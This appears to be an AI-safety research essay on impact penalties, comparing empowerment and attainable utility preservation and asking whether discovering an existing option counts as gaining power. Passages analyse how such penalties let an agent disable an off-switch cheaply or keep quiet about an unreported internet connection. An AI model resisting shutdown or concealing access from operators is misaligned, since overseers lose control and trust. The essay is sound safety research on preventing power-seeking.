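To prove it, let K stand for which channel is real, and suppose the agent chooses its action A without knowing K. Now compare an observer who sees only the reading S′ with another who sees S′ and is also told K. Extra information can't make the second observer know less about the action:

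I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S′, K)

On its own, K gives no information about A, because the agent chose without knowing K. The right-hand side is therefore the mutual information within each possible channel, averaged over the channels. If P(k) is the probability of channel k and Iₖ is the mutual information within it, then:

I(A; S′) ≤ Σ P(k) · Iₖ(A; S′)

This holds for every mix of actions, including the one that is best for the belief-averaged channel. With that mix, the left-hand side equals the capacity of the belief-averaged channel. On the right, no Iₖ can exceed the capacity of channel k. Therefore:

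Capacity of the belief-averaged channel ≤ average of the possible capacities

Once the agent learns which channel is real, its belief-averaged channel is that channel. The right-hand side is therefore the agent's expected capacity after learning, and the left-hand side is its current capacity. The same proof covers partial learning if K is the agent's observation rather than the channel itself.

Salge and colleagues published a form of the result, citing a proof by Philippe Capdepuy. They call the belief-averaged figure "context-free" empowerment, and show that it is at most the empowerment of an agent that knows roughly what state the world is in, which is at most that of an agent that knows the state exactly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain this intuitively in *Keep Your Options Open* by noting that an agent can always ignore what it has observed.

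The result holds on average, so a particular discovery can still lower the belief-averaged capacity. Suppose a door has one button, and the agent is 90 percent sure that the button works. The belief-averaged capacity is then 0.76 bits. If the agent reads a maintenance notice, it has a 90 percent chance of learning that the button works, which raises the capacity to 1 bit, and a 10 percent chance of learning that the button is dead, which lowers it to zero. The average afterwards is 0.9 bits, higher than 0.76. The average of possible capacities starts at 0.9 bits and also moves to 1 or zero. It changes when the agent learns whether it can open the door, but over many such notices the average change is zero.

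The proof also assumes that the agent assigned some probability to what it later learns. An agent that is certain of something false needn't gain anything from being corrected. If it is certain that the left button works and then reads on the label that the right one does, its belief-averaged capacity is 1 bit before and after. The proof also doesn't cover the child who has never connected the keypad with the door. Becoming aware of the keypad adds new actions to the child's channel. This can't lower the channel's capacity, which is a maximum over all ways of assigning probabilities to actions, including those that give the new actions zero probability. But with a single attempt, the gain is tiny, because the child starts with zero bits and even a visitor who knows what the keypad is for has only 0.00005 bits.

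### More attempts, and looking between them

Now suppose the agent has two attempts instead of one, and each plan counts as a single action, including plans that depend on what the agent sees along the way. Pressing one button and then, if necessary, the other is certain to open the door, and waiting twice is certain to leave it closed. The belief-averaged capacity is therefore already 1 bit before the agent reads the label, the same as the true channel's capacity, so reading the label doesn't increase it.

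If extra presses do no harm, the agent doesn't need to look at the door, because it can press both buttons. Looking matters if any press on an open door shuts it again. Then no fixed sequence of two presses has more than a one-half chance of leaving the door open, so the capacity without feedback remains 0.32 bits. An agent that looks after its first press can stop if it has succeeded, which brings the capacity back to 1 bit.

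According to Salge and colleagues, most empowerment calculations assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. They suspect that allowing feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. This is plausible for an agent that already knows what its actions will do, since it learns little from observing the results. But for an agent that is unsure, like the one at this panel, feedback can triple the calculated empowerment.

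Two attempts hardly help at the keypad. They double the chance of success to 2 in 10,000 and the belief-averaged capacity to about 0.0001 bits. The gap closes completely only when the agent has time to try every code. At five seconds a try, and assuming that wrong codes do no harm, the figures are:

| Codes the agent can try | Time | Chance of opening the door | Belief-averaged capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
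| 1 | 5 seconds | 0.01% | 0.00005 bits |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 0.02% | 0.0001 bits |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 1% | 0.005 bits |
| 1,000 | 83 minutes | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| 5,000 | 7 hours | 50% | 0.32 bits |
| 10,000 | 14 hours | 100% | 1 bit |

An agent with seven hours at the keypad is in the same position as an agent with one press at the panel. How much power the slip of paper adds therefore depends on the period over which power is measured. It adds almost one bit over ten seconds and nothing over fourteen hours. The child's figure stays at zero over any period, because no plan the child can form involves the keypad. Over long periods, then, being unaware of the keypad reduces power far more than not knowing the code.

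### Which quantity researchers compute

Most published work computes the capacity of the true channel, or of a model that the researchers treat as true. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) defines empowerment as an inherent property of the cycle of perception and action between an agent and its environment. On that definition, the agent's beliefs about its actuators are irrelevant. Salge and colleagues likewise say that an agent's actual empowerment depends on its body and its world. They call the value an agent calculates from its own model an "approximation" of its empowerment.

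They mostly take this objective view. In the 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues assume that their simulated builder, which rearranges a world of blocks, has an exact model of what its actions do. They add that little is known about how the theory of empowerment works when an agent is still learning and its model is incomplete.

When researchers do allow for ignorance, it is usually ignorance about the current state of the world. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* explains that an agent guided by empowerment needs an empowerment value for each state to compare them. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can move in four directions on an infinite grid. If it knows its coordinates, it can predict four distinct results and has 2 bits of empowerment. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict which coordinates any move will lead to, and its context-free empowerment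 is zero. They note that an outside observer with perfect information would calculate the highest value. The result also depends on the sensors, because an agent that sensed which direction it had moved in instead of where it was would have 2 bits even when lost.

Klyubin and colleagues distinguish "objective" empowerment, which requires full information about the state of the world, from a "subjective" version that uses only what the agent has learned through its sensors. They tried this on a Sony AIBO robot dog lying on a desk. Every two seconds, the dog tilted its head to a random angle and took a reading from an infrared distance sensor. A book stood in front of it part of the time. The calculated empowerment was higher when it took account of whether the book was there, because the book changed how a tilt affected the sensor. Information about the book plays the same role here as the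 label does for an agent at the panel.

A designer who wants to avoid penalizing discovery could base the penalty on the capacity of the true channel. In the office example, this capacity would rise when the administrator turned on the second agent's e-mail tool, but not when the first agent read its configuration file. However, computing it requires knowing what every one of the agent's actions would really do, and an agent that computes its own penalty has only its model of their effects.

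### Agents that learn the model as they go

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment both with known models and with a learned one. In the first set of simulations, the agent knew how its environment worked and always took the action leading to the state with the highest empowerment. They used three standard control problems:

- In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright but is too weak to do so in one push. The agent looked three steps ahead, built up momentum by swinging the pendulum back and forth, and then balanced it. Its behavior was close to the optimal solution, although nobody had told it that upright was the goal.
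- In the second, the agent had to keep a bicycle from falling over. It stayed up for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered.
- The third was the acrobot, which resembles a gymnast hanging from a bar who can apply force only at the hips. The agent swung up into a handstand and held it. It had some help, since one of its three actions was a ready-made balancing routine that works only close to the handstand.

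In the second part, the agent had to learn how the pendulum worked while controlling it. It used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent updated this model every ten steps, and each episode lasted 500 steps. The researchers compared the agent with RMAX, a learning algorithm that explores its surroundings exhaustively. Unlike the empowerment agent, RMAX had an explicit goal of balancing the pendulum as quickly as possible.

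The empowerment agent reached steady performance after 3 episodes, while RMAX needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely the researchers divided up the possible states. The empowerment agent's final performance was worse, at about 56 against 78 for RMAX. It learned faster partly because its Gaussian process could generalize from a few examples, while RMAX used a grid and had to visit nearly every cell. RMAX also had to learn what counted as success.

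For the question of discovery, the most important detail is how the agent scored states it didn't yet understand. If c is the empowerment calculated from the model, and u is the uncertainty of the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent used:

Score = c + u · (log N − c)

The agent considers N action sequences, which can give an empowerment of at most log N. At full uncertainty the agent assumes this maximum, which encourages it to investigate. In the pendulum task N was 125, so the maximum was about 7 bits. Suppose the model estimates a state's empowerment at 3 bits and the uncertainty is one half. The state scores 5 bits, and if the agent then becomes certain that 3 was correct, the score falls by 2 bits. Learning lowers this score, whereas empowerment averaged over the agent's beliefs would on average have stayed the same or risen. Penalizing increases in this score would therefore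 penalize the agent for approaching the unknown rather than for what it found there.

A measure used by Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, probably rises with learning. They trained two networks to predict what the agent would sense next, and gave only one of them the agent's action. The agent's extra reward was the difference between the two networks' errors. If the network given the action hasn't learned what that action does, the information should improve its predictions little, so the reward should be small. The reward can grow once the network has learned, even if the world stays the same.

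Researchers had disagreed about whether seeking empowerment leads an agent to explore. Some thought it gave an agent no reason to improve its model, while others replied that an agent needs a good model to control what it senses. Massari and colleagues tested this by giving an agent an extra reward inspired by empowerment. In a task with three connected rooms, this agent took about 670,000 steps on average to succeed, compared with 6.7 million for an agent with no extra reward and 330,000 for one rewarded for novelty. It was the fastest of the three in a task with a key and a corridor, but there was no significant difference in another task with a locked door. These experiments support the view that such a reward can encourage exploration, but the reward matches empowerment only under several assumptions about the networks.

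### Empowerment and competence

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug et al., 2025) uses a separate word, "competence", for what an agent gains by learning. It treats empowerment as a property of a state and its environment, independent of how any particular agent behaves. An agent has "maximal competence" if it has found a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves or maximizes the available empowerment. The paper lists two ways to increase empowerment: moving to a more empowered state, and changing the agent or its environment. In these terms, an agent that reads the label on the panel becomes more competent but not more empowered.

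Their experiments follow the same division. They first calculated the empowerment of every square in a small grid world, then trained agents to seek out squares with high values, and finally gave the agents particular goals to reach. The values stayed fixed as the agents improved. Pre-trained agents generally learned the final task with less data than agents that started from scratch. The advantage was clearest for simple learning algorithms, while PPO, a more advanced one, showed no clear improvement. The experiments show that researchers can separate empowerment from competence in practice, at least in a world small enough to calculate every value, but they don't settle which of the two a penalty should measure.

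Schneider and colleagues also had to decide how far ahead to look. With a horizon of 32 steps, the agent could reach nearly every square from every other, so the map was almost uniform. They therefore used "discounted empowerment", which adds up the figures for one step, two steps and so on, multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each additional step.

The panel and the keypad differ much more on this measure than they do for a single attempt. Suppose each press or code takes one step, wrong attempts do no harm, and the sum continues indefinitely. The true channel has 1 bit at every horizon, for a total of 20. Under the agent's beliefs, the panel has 0.32 bits at one step and 1 bit from then on, for a total of 19.3. The keypad's total is about 0.02, because the agent would need thousands of steps to make real progress, and the weights are negligible by then. Reading the label raises the total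 by less than 4 percent, while learning the code raises it almost a thousandfold. This fits the common intuition that only the agent at the panel could open the door all along.

### Objections to an empowerment-based penalty

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues consider using empowerment to prevent side effects and find two problems. The first arises if designers reward the agent for empowerment. The agent would avoid irreversible damage, but it would also have a reason to interfere with other people. In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can't do anything with the sushi after the customer eats it, so an agent rewarded for keeping its options open might take the dish off the belt. This objection has little to do with learning, and it applies to rewarding empowerment, whereas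 a power penalty discourages the agent from gaining power.

Their second objection is to penalizing a loss of empowerment compared with a baseline. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can reliably produce, not on which ones, so an agent that destroyed a vase but gained an equally useful object might have the same empowerment as before and receive no penalty. In their example, the agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks.

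This objection does apply to learning, and it affects penalties on gains as well as losses. Suppose an agent that can sense both a bell and a vault door believes that a button rings the bell, then learns that it opens the vault. Before the discovery, the agent expects to choose between ringing the bell and leaving it silent, which is 1 bit. Afterwards, it can choose between opening the vault and leaving it shut, which is also 1 bit. The true channel hasn't changed, and the belief-averaged capacity is the same as before, so a penalty based on either would be zero even though the agent has learned how to open a vault. If the agent had instead learned that a button it thought was dead rings a bell, the belief-averaged capacity would have risen by 1 bit.

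## Attainable utility under the agent's current model

Attainable utility measures how well the agent can achieve a particular goal, so opening a vault and ringing a bell can count differently even where empowerment treats them alike. If one of the auxiliary goals requires the vault to be open, attainable utility for that goal rises when the agent learns which button opens it. But attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't necessarily penalize the agent for learning this. AUP compares what the agent predicts it could achieve after acting with what it predicts it could achieve after doing nothing, and the agent makes both predictions before it learns which button works. The penalty therefore depends on what the agent expects to learn, and is zero in several ordinary situations.

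### A score that depends on belief

Turner says attainable utility depends on an agent's beliefs, not necessarily on what could really happen. The same event can affect two agents differently because of their capabilities, goals, vantage points and knowledge. If the sea covers a forest, deer become less able to survive there and fish become more able. Ore in the hills is worth little to settlers whose tools can't reach it, and settlers with the right tools gain nothing from it if they don't know it's there.

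Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Theory* explains impact as a change in how well someone can get what they want. It asks readers to imagine being in a maze, wanting only to reach a gray tile, and then becoming unable to reach it. In the comments, Turner says that this feels like a setback only once the person understands the maze's rules well enough to realize what has happened. The path may have closed earlier. By the same reasoning, a person gains from an option they didn't know they had when they find out about it, however long they have had it.

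Another reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger announces an address. The address determines what the driver does next, but Turner replied that it leaves the driver's attainable utility unchanged, so the driver has only learned something. This is right if the driver doesn't care about the destination and expected to be given one. But if the driver's goal is to get this passenger home, and the passenger has fallen asleep without saying where home is, finding the address on a luggage tag would raise the driver's attainable utility a great deal, much as the slip of paper does for the visitor at the keypad.

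These comments are about how people experience events, but they also apply to AUP because the agent's own model supplies the predictions in the penalty. The alternative would be to count every result that some course of action would in fact bring about. Turner rejected that idea in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, saying it would be wrong to tell people they have the power to win the lottery. Buying the ticket with the right number would win it, but they don't know which number that is.

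Another of Turner's examples is a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. A bizarre sequence of twitches might incapacitate anyone who saw it, so the best possible plan could still score well, but the person has no way of finding it. Turner prefers to measure how well a given learning algorithm, with a given history of observations, would do at many different goals from that position. When asked how to work out which plans an algorithm could find, Turner suggested restricting its data or stopping its search after a certain time, but had no clean answer.

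### What it costs to read the label

The panel with two buttons shows how AUP treats learning. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is for the door to be open after one more press, scored 1 if it is open and 0 if it isn't. The agent can press whenever it likes, but only once, because a wrong press bolts the door. A technician is about to screw the panel to the wall, so the agent can read the label on the back only now. To keep the numbers simple, later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

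The agent's attainable utility is 0.5 before it reads the label, when it can only guess, and 1 afterward. Whether AUP penalizes this increase depends on the agent's predictions.

**The agent foresees what it will learn.** It doesn't know what the label says, but it knows that the label will identify the right button. If the label says "left", the agent will press left and succeed, and if it says "right", the agent will press right and succeed. The two predictions are:

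Read the label: ½ · max(1, 0) + ½ · max(0, 1) = 1

Do nothing: max(½, ½) = ½

The penalty is 0.5, multiplied by the scale λ.

**The agent's estimates ignore future learning.** Some planners choose the best plan under their present beliefs, without allowing for the plan to change when new information arrives. Such an agent averages over the two possible panels before picking a button, so it predicts 0.5 whether or not it reads the label, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for a planner that assumes it will know everything from the next step onward, because it predicts 1 in both cases.

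If the agent is certain that the technician will announce the right button before leaving, it predicts an attainable utility of 1 whether it reads the label or does nothing, so the penalty for reading is zero. If it thinks there is only an 80 percent chance of an announcement, doing nothing has an attainable utility of 0.9, and the penalty for reading the label is 0.1.

Suppose the agent turns the panel over to dust it, not knowing there is a label. It predicts an attainable utility of 0.5 whether it dusts or does nothing, so the penalty is zero. When it then sees the label, its attainable utility jumps to 1, but AUP doesn't penalize the increase retroactively.

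| Situation | Predicted score if the agent turns the panel over | Predicted score if it does nothing | Penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It foresees what it will learn | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its estimates ignore future learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The news would arrive anyway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It doesn't foresee the discovery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first and last rows, the agent performs the same action, learns the same fact and ends up equally able to open the door. AUP penalizes the agent for what it expects to learn, regardless of what it then learns. An agent that gives a 10 percent chance to there being a label predicts a score of 0.55 if it looks, and is penalized 0.05 whether or not it finds one. If one panel in ten has a label, the total penalty for an agent that checks many panels equals its total gain in attainable utility. An agent that never suspects there are labels gains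 just as much and receives no penalty.

AUP assigns zero penalty to unexpected acquisitions as well as unexpected discoveries. For example, an agent that moves a coat and unexpectedly finds a key in the pocket has acquired something, but AUP doesn't penalize it.

Before taking the size of the difference, AUP also averages over what the agent might learn, so good and bad news can cancel out. In the example of the door with one button, the agent is 90 percent sure the button will work. If it reads the maintenance notice, its attainable utility will become either 1 or 0, but the average is still 0.9. AUP therefore doesn't penalize reading the notice, although doing so is certain to change what the agent thinks it can do.

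### Using the option afterwards

After reading the label, the agent still has to press the button. Its attainable utility is 1 if it presses now, and also 1 if it does nothing, because it can press later. The penalty for opening the door is therefore zero. If later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, as in the 2019 experiments, waiting one step gives 0.996 and the penalty is 0.004.

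For the same reason, disabling the off-switch incurred almost no penalty when AUP looked only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues dealt with that case by predicting several steps of inaction, but that doesn't help here, because the button on the panel will still work however long the agent waits.

The same goes for reading the label if there is no technician. An agent that can read it at any time loses almost nothing by waiting one step. With the same discount factor, reading now and pressing on the next step gives 0.996, while waiting a step first gives 0.992, so the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.004. Even when the agent foresees the discovery, then, AUP penalizes it heavily only if the opportunity is about to disappear.

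How much 0.004 matters depends on the scale. *Towards a New Impact Measure* divides each penalty by N times the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, where N is a budget. If making the paperclip changes attainable utility by 0.0001 and N is 10, a difference of 0.004 becomes a penalty of 4. The agent's task can be worth at most 1, so the agent would never press the button. But a scale that strict would also rule out many harmless actions that only save a step.

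Other auxiliary goals may also lead AUP to penalize the press heavily. If one of them is to keep the door shut, and the door can't be closed again, pressing the button reduces the attainable utility for that goal from 1 to 0. But this penalty is for the damage to that goal, and it is just as large if the agent has always known which button to press.

### What happens after a surprise

AUP stops counting an unforeseen discovery once it has happened because it recalculates the baseline at every step. Turner introduced this feature for a good reason, illustrated by an example called "Bad Priors". A person can switch an agent off, but must spend one turn preparing the off-switch first. The agent thinks it is unlikely to be switched off and stays where it is. Then it sees the person preparing the switch and believes it will almost certainly be shut down.

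If AUP still compared outcomes with the agent's original expectations, staying on would count as normal, and the agent could disable the switch with little penalty to make its mistaken forecast come true. Turner's rule uses the agent's current beliefs for the comparison. The agent now expects to be shut down if it does nothing, so disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve. The resulting penalty is high enough that the agent leaves the switch alone.

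In this example, the surprise is bad news for the agent, and resetting the baseline stops it from resisting. When the surprise is good news, the same reset lets the agent keep the gain. An agent that accidentally reads the label has a baseline of 1 from then on, so the ability to open the door counts as part of its ordinary situation.

Since AUP also penalizes losses, the agent is then penalized for giving the option up. Suppose an agent learns that it has an internet connection its operators don't know about, as happened in Anthropic's security tests. Suppose one auxiliary goal requires internet access, so that its attainable utility is 1 with the connection and 0 without it. Disconnecting would incur a penalty of λ. So would reporting the connection, if the agent predicts that the operators will respond by closing it. Keeping quiet would incur no penalty. This gives the agent a reason not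 to report the connection, though it might still do so if its task rewards that enough.

### Beliefs stay level on average, but scores can rise

Turner's 2018 argument that the penalty is consistent over time relies on the claim that an agent never expects to update its model in any particular direction. Under this consistency theorem, an agent that evaluates a plan in advance should expect to reach the same evaluation after completing part of it. Otherwise, it might have a reason to change its plans or tamper with its penalty partway through.

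The claim is true of beliefs. Before reading the label, the agent gives the left button a one-half chance of being right. It expects that probability to change to either 1 or 0, with equal chance, so the average stays at one-half. An agent that expected to become more confident in the left button should already be more confident in it.

But average attainable utility can change even when the average belief doesn't. Let p be the probability that the left button is correct. An agent with one press and no further chance to learn will choose the button more likely to be correct, so its attainable utility is the larger of p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, this makes a V that rises in straight lines from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 0 and p = 1. Reading the label moves the agent from the bottom of the V to one of the tips, which doubles its average attainable utility but leaves the average of p at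 0.5.

This holds for any goal. Let b be the agent's present beliefs, let b_o be its beliefs after an observation o, and let V be the best expected score that it could get with no further learning. The agent could always ignore the observation and carry on with the plan that was best before. Because its new beliefs average out to its old ones, that plan would score V(b) on average. Picking the best plan after each observation can't do worse, so:

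Σ P(o) · V(b_o) ≥ V(b)

In mathematical terms, V is convex in belief, just as the capacity of a channel was convex in the previous calculations of empowerment.

The two sides are equal when no possible observation would change the agent's choice. Suppose a colleague gives hints about which button is correct, and the hints are accurate 80 percent of the time. An agent that starts with no idea will follow the hint, which raises its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.8. An agent that is already 90 percent sure of the left button will become 97 percent sure if the hint is "left" and 69 percent sure if the hint is "right". It presses left in either case, so its average attainable utility stays at 0.9. If this is the only chance to ask, and the agents foresee all this, AUP penalizes the first agent by 0.3 for asking and does not penalize the second.

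These figures leave out the value of any further learning. The first agent in the table counts that value, so its attainable utility is already 1 before it reads the label, since its best plan is to read the label and then press the right button. Reading doesn't raise its attainable utility, but doing nothing lowers it to 0.5 because the technician then seals the panel, and this loss produces the penalty of 0.5. An agent that counts further learning never expects its attainable utility to rise. Turner makes the related point that an agent with consistent beliefs shouldn't expect to gain power on balance. Someone who thinks they can't get out of a box will see themselves as gaining power only when they are surprised, for instance when somebody lets them out.

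Turner's claim therefore supports the theorem for an ideal planner that accounts for everything it might learn. An agent that ignores future learning can have consistent beliefs and still underestimate its later abilities every time. At each new panel it predicts 0.5, then reads the label and finds that it can get 1. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between.

### Learning to think better

An agent can also become more capable by improving how it plans or learns. In 2018, Turner conjectured that AUP would steeply penalize general self-improvement as soon as the agent realized the improvement would be beneficial. A useful improvement must make the agent more capable for at least one step, and a general one would raise attainable utility for all the auxiliary goals at once, producing a large penalty. Improving a method that is useful only for the present task would change most of these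 utilities much less. Turner therefore expected the agent to make only the minimal improvements its task required.

To catch improvements that wear off, *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes one comparison right after the action and another after a period of waiting, then applies the larger penalty. But Turner lists self-improvement as one of the proposal's open problems, because the formal setup couldn't represent it properly.

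Attainable utility is defined as the score of the best plan, which creates a difficulty because it assumes perfect reasoning. Under this definition, an agent that has read the note about 3 to the power of 100 already has an attainable utility of 1, so getting better at arithmetic doesn't increase it. In practice, an agent that hasn't done the calculation might estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in one attempt.

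Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar example. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible seems to need many computers, yet its optimal policy is to write down the correct digits. Turner agreed that the formal models don't cover an agent that thinks about its own thinking and realizes that more computers would give it more abilities.

Timing is another difficulty. Turner expected the penalty to apply once the agent realized an improvement was possible. But by then the agent could also make the improvement on the next step, so doing nothing has almost the same attainable utility as starting now. The penalty is large only if the opportunity is about to pass, such as when someone offers the agent extra computers for one day. If the agent can rewrite its planning software whenever it likes, the penalty for each step of the work is about equal to the attainable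 utility lost in a short delay.

The conjecture is more convincing for an agent that estimates its abilities from its past performance and doesn't assume it would improve itself later. Its estimate for doing nothing would stay low, so a general improvement would look large by comparison. But that agent would have to predict the benefit of an improvement it was about to make, yet ignore the same improvement when predicting what would happen if it waited.

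### Penalizing only progress on the agent's own goal

In 2020, Turner proposed a version that drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes an agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. An agent might find a loophole in any auxiliary goal. For example, if the auxiliary goal were to stay switched on, the agent could build a machine that restricts the agent whenever it pursues that goal. Its measured ability to stay switched on would remain the same while it gained power for its real purposes. An agent can't use this trick to hide an increase in its ability to achieve its own goal.

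If V is attainable utility for the agent's own goal, the new penalty comes to:

λ · max(V after acting − V after doing nothing, 0) / (V now − discounted V after doing nothing)

The numerator counts only increases. It also leaves out any reward the agent receives at that step, so the agent can collect rewards freely as long as it doesn't become more powerful. The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. Turner added it because a very capable agent may already have an attainable utility close to the maximum, so even dangerous gains would otherwise look small.

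Suppose the agent's own goal is to open the door, and it gets a reward of 1 when the door opens. If the technician is about to seal the panel, reading the label raises attainable utility by 0.5 compared with doing nothing, and idling would lose the agent about 0.5. The ratio is about 1, so the penalty is about λ. If there is no technician, reading the label gains the agent only 0.004, but idling also loses it only 0.004, so the ratio is again about 1. Under this version, the penalty for a foreseen discovery that helps with the task is therefore about λ, even if the agent could make the discovery tomorrow. In that case, the penalty under the original version was only 0.004λ.

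The agent is not penalized for pressing the button here, because once the door is open there is no more reward to attain. It is still not penalized for a discovery it didn't foresee, nor for one it foresaw that doesn't help with its task. For example, an agent whose goal is to draft letters can learn the code to every door in the building without penalty, as long as it sees no use for open doors in drafting letters.

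The heavy penalty for reading the label reflects a more general problem, since the formula penalizes almost any step of the agent's best plan at about the same rate. Turner later called it "weird" that the formula penalized the agent for moving toward its objective, and came to prefer penalizing the average increase over many goals. The formula was meant to let an agent carry out plans with the resources it already has while penalizing it for gaining more. Turner compared this aim to letting someone explore freely as long as they stay between 1,000 and 1,400 feet above sea level, and doubted that any simple formula would capture it.

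### Power the agent could easily work out

In a 2021 discussion of this version on an AI safety forum, a commenter imagined an agent that wants to make paperclips and is intelligent enough to invent tiny machines that would turn the whole world into paperclips. The commenter argued that if the agent could easily discover how to build the machines, building them wouldn't seem to give it more power than it already had. The penalty might therefore fail to prevent a catastrophe.

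For an ideal planner, the objection follows directly from the definition. The best plan for making paperclips already includes designing and building the machines, so the attainable utility is high from the start, and waiting a day hardly lowers it. A bounded planner's estimates leave the machines out until it has the idea. Having the idea is an unforeseen discovery, so it isn't penalized, and afterwards the baseline includes the machines. In both cases, the agent receives little penalty for gaining the ability to build them.

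The denominator in the 2020 version partly addresses this by making small differences count. Each step toward building the machines would receive a penalty of about λ, however little a delay would matter. But the calculation for the label shows that each step toward making an ordinary paperclip would receive about the same penalty, so the formula can't single out the catastrophic plan unless something else makes that plan less attractive.

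Auxiliary goals provide a better answer. Turning the world into paperclips would destroy the agent's ability to achieve almost anything else, and the original AUP penalizes losses of that ability as well as gains. It would heavily penalize releasing the machines even if the agent had always known how to build them. The objection is strongest against penalties that measure only increases in power, and weaker against AUP as a way of preventing damage. It is harder for either version to restrain an agent that uses an easily discovered option to gain influence without destroying much.

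### What the AUP experiments tested

The experiments provide little evidence on whether learning about one's own options counts as gaining power, because the agents mostly had complete knowledge of their surroundings or learned about them beforehand.

In the 2018 experiments, the main agents planned using the simulator that ran their small grid worlds, so they could look up the result of any sequence of moves. Each auxiliary goal was to bring the board into a particular arrangement, and the agents could calculate exactly which arrangements they could reach. A second kind of agent learned by trial and error. It first learned its scores for the auxiliary goals, then used them to learn which actions to take under the penalty.

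In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues came closer to testing an agent that learns while the penalty applies. One of their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action in each situation serves a goal and revises the table after every step. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. It acted at random for the first 4,000, then followed its best policy so far, with a 20 percent chance of a random move. It learned its scores for 30 random auxiliary goals at the same time as the penalty based on them.

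The penalty for a given move could therefore change during training while the world stayed the same. At the learning rate Turner and colleagues used, each new experience completely replaced the previous estimate. An action could carry a small penalty until the agent learned where it led, and then a large one. They proved that the penalty eventually settles if the agent explores enough, and they judged the agents by their behavior at the end of training, when an agent in such a small world had little left to discover.

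A table of this kind also lists only positions on the board, not what the agent knows. If an agent read a label without changing the board, it would stay in the same row, so reading the label would affect the penalty only through the time it took. This corresponds to the case where the agent's estimates ignore future learning.

The SafeLife experiments of 2020 separated learning from the penalty almost completely. Turner and colleagues trained their main agent for five million steps in most tasks, in three stages:

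- For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random, and the researchers used what it saw to train a network that reduced each view of the game to a single number. This number became the reward for the auxiliary goal.
- For the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could achieve that goal from each situation.
- For the last 3.9 million steps, the researchers kept the second network fixed and trained the agent on its task with the penalty, increasing λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

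If the agent found a useful trick in the last stage, the fixed network could account for it only as far as the trick resembled something from the earlier stages. The researchers didn't examine this, but some of their other results show that the penalty depends on how well the agent has learned to estimate its auxiliary scores. AUP cut side effects to about half of what an unpenalized agent caused when the agent trained on eight levels of one task, but only to 78 percent when every episode took place in a new level. The researchers suspected that a single number couldn't describe so many levels, which made the auxiliary reward noisy and the penalty less meaningful.

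Adding more auxiliary goals didn't help either. With one goal, the agent earned a reward of 30.9 and had a side effect score of 2.19. With four, its reward fell to 9.6 and its side effect score rose to 3.77. With eight, it earned almost nothing. This surprised the researchers, since extra goals had reduced side effects in the small grid worlds.

| Agent | How it knew what it could achieve | Could its estimates change while the penalty applied? |
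|---|---|---|
| 2018 planner | Access to the simulator | No |
| 2019 planner | A perfect model, looking nine steps ahead | No |
| 2019 Q-learner | Trial and error over 6,000 episodes | Yes, during training |
| 2020 SafeLife agent | A network trained for a million steps | No |

None of these experiments tested the discovery of a latent option. The 2020 paper notes that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in settings where the agent can see only part of the world, and in a 2021 interview Turner still left uncertainty about the environment to future work. A small test could address this. The correct button on the panel would have to change between episodes, so that the agent couldn't simply memorize it, and the agent would need to remember what it had read. Researchers could then vary whether the agent expected to find a label and whether it could read the label later, and check whether the penalty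 moved between 0.5 and zero as the calculations predict.

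## Dividing a rise in measured power into discovery and acquisition

Designers who want to penalize acquisition but not discovery, or to penalize them at different rates, need to know how much of a rise in measured power came from each. This is easy when only the agent's model or only the world has changed. When both have changed, the split depends partly on how the designers calculate it.

Let P(m, s) be measured power. Here s is the state of the world, including the agent's equipment, and m is the model that predicts what the agent could achieve from that state. P could be attainable utility, empowerment or another measure. Suppose the agent starts with model m₀ in state s₀ and ends with model m₁ in state s₁. The total change is P(m₁, s₁) − P(m₀, s₀), and it splits into two parts:

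Acquisition = P(m₁, s₁) − P(m₁, s₀)

Discovery = P(m₁, s₀) − P(m₀, s₀)

The discovery part is the change in measured power from changing only the model, and the acquisition part is the change from then changing only the state. The two parts always sum to the total rise because the term P(m₁, s₀) cancels when we add them.

In the office example, let P be 1 if the agent could send e-mail outside the company and 0 if it couldn't. When the agent whose tool was on all along reads the configuration file, only its model changes, so the whole rise is discovery. The other agent already knew what an e-mail tool does once someone turns it on, so only the state changes and the whole rise is acquisition.

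*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) applies the same calculation outside AI safety, to a person whose credit score has risen. The lender may have adopted a new scoring model, the person may have become richer, or both may have happened. Their method gives each possible cause a share of the change. It requires that the shares add up to the total change and that anything that stayed the same gets a share of zero.

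### Which model to use before and after

A penalty compares power before with power after, and the designers choose which model to use for each figure.

| Model used for "before" | Model used for "after" | Change that the penalty measures | Includes discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | P(m₀, s₁) − P(m₀, s₀) | No |
| New | New | P(m₁, s₁) − P(m₁, s₀) | No |
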